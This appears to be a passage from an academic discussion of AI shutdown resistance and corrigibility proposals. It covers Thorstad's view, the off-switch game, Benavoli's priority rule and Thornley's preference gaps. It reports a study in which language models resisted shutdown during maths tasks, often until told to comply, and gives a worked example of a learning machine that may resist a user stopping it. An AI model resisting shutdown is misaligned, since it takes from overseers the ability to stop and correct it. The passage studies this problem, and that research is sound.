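Thorstad doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile because he thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is weak. He discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. In later tests at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks in the original study involved serious harm.

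He also argues that if people urgently ask a machine to shut down, it should think a catastrophe more likely, and that a machine that cares about human preferences would then want to stop. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it has the same weakness, which is that a machine already certain of what people want learns nothing from the request.

Benavoli and colleagues propose instead that obeying a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over every other goal. This lets the machine pursue its task fully when nobody has told it to stop. Taken strictly, it also means the machine would give up its entire task to become even slightly more likely to obey.

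### Does the gap come from tastes or beliefs?

A trajectory specifies the machine's whole life, including what it achieves. When the machine compares two of them, there is no unknown state of the world for it to have beliefs about. By the test from the heirloom example, where the agent still could not rank its options once nothing remained uncertain, Thornley's gaps come from tastes. (He uses "preference" only as shorthand for behaviour, so "tastes" here means a trained pattern of choice.)

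One could produce a similar gap from beliefs, but a large enough bonus for one option would close it unless the range of possible values were unlimited. Thornley's gap remains whatever the bonus. Suppose that running for another day is worth between −1 and 1 to the user, as far as the machine knows, and that stopping is worth 0. Under the unanimity rule, the machine does not rank the two. If someone offers the user a bonus of 2 for the extra day, running is worth at least 1 under every distribution, so the machine prefers it.

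Learning can close the gap too. If the machine observes the user until the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6, it prefers to keep running and may resist a user who tries to stop it. This kind of gap lasts only while the relevant range of beliefs stays wide enough. That could be forever if the user's preferences change by no known law, but not if the machine learns to predict them. Thornley's gap can last even if the user's preferences never change, because it does not depend on what the machine knows about the user. It requires that the training worked and that the machine keeps the preferences it was trained to have.
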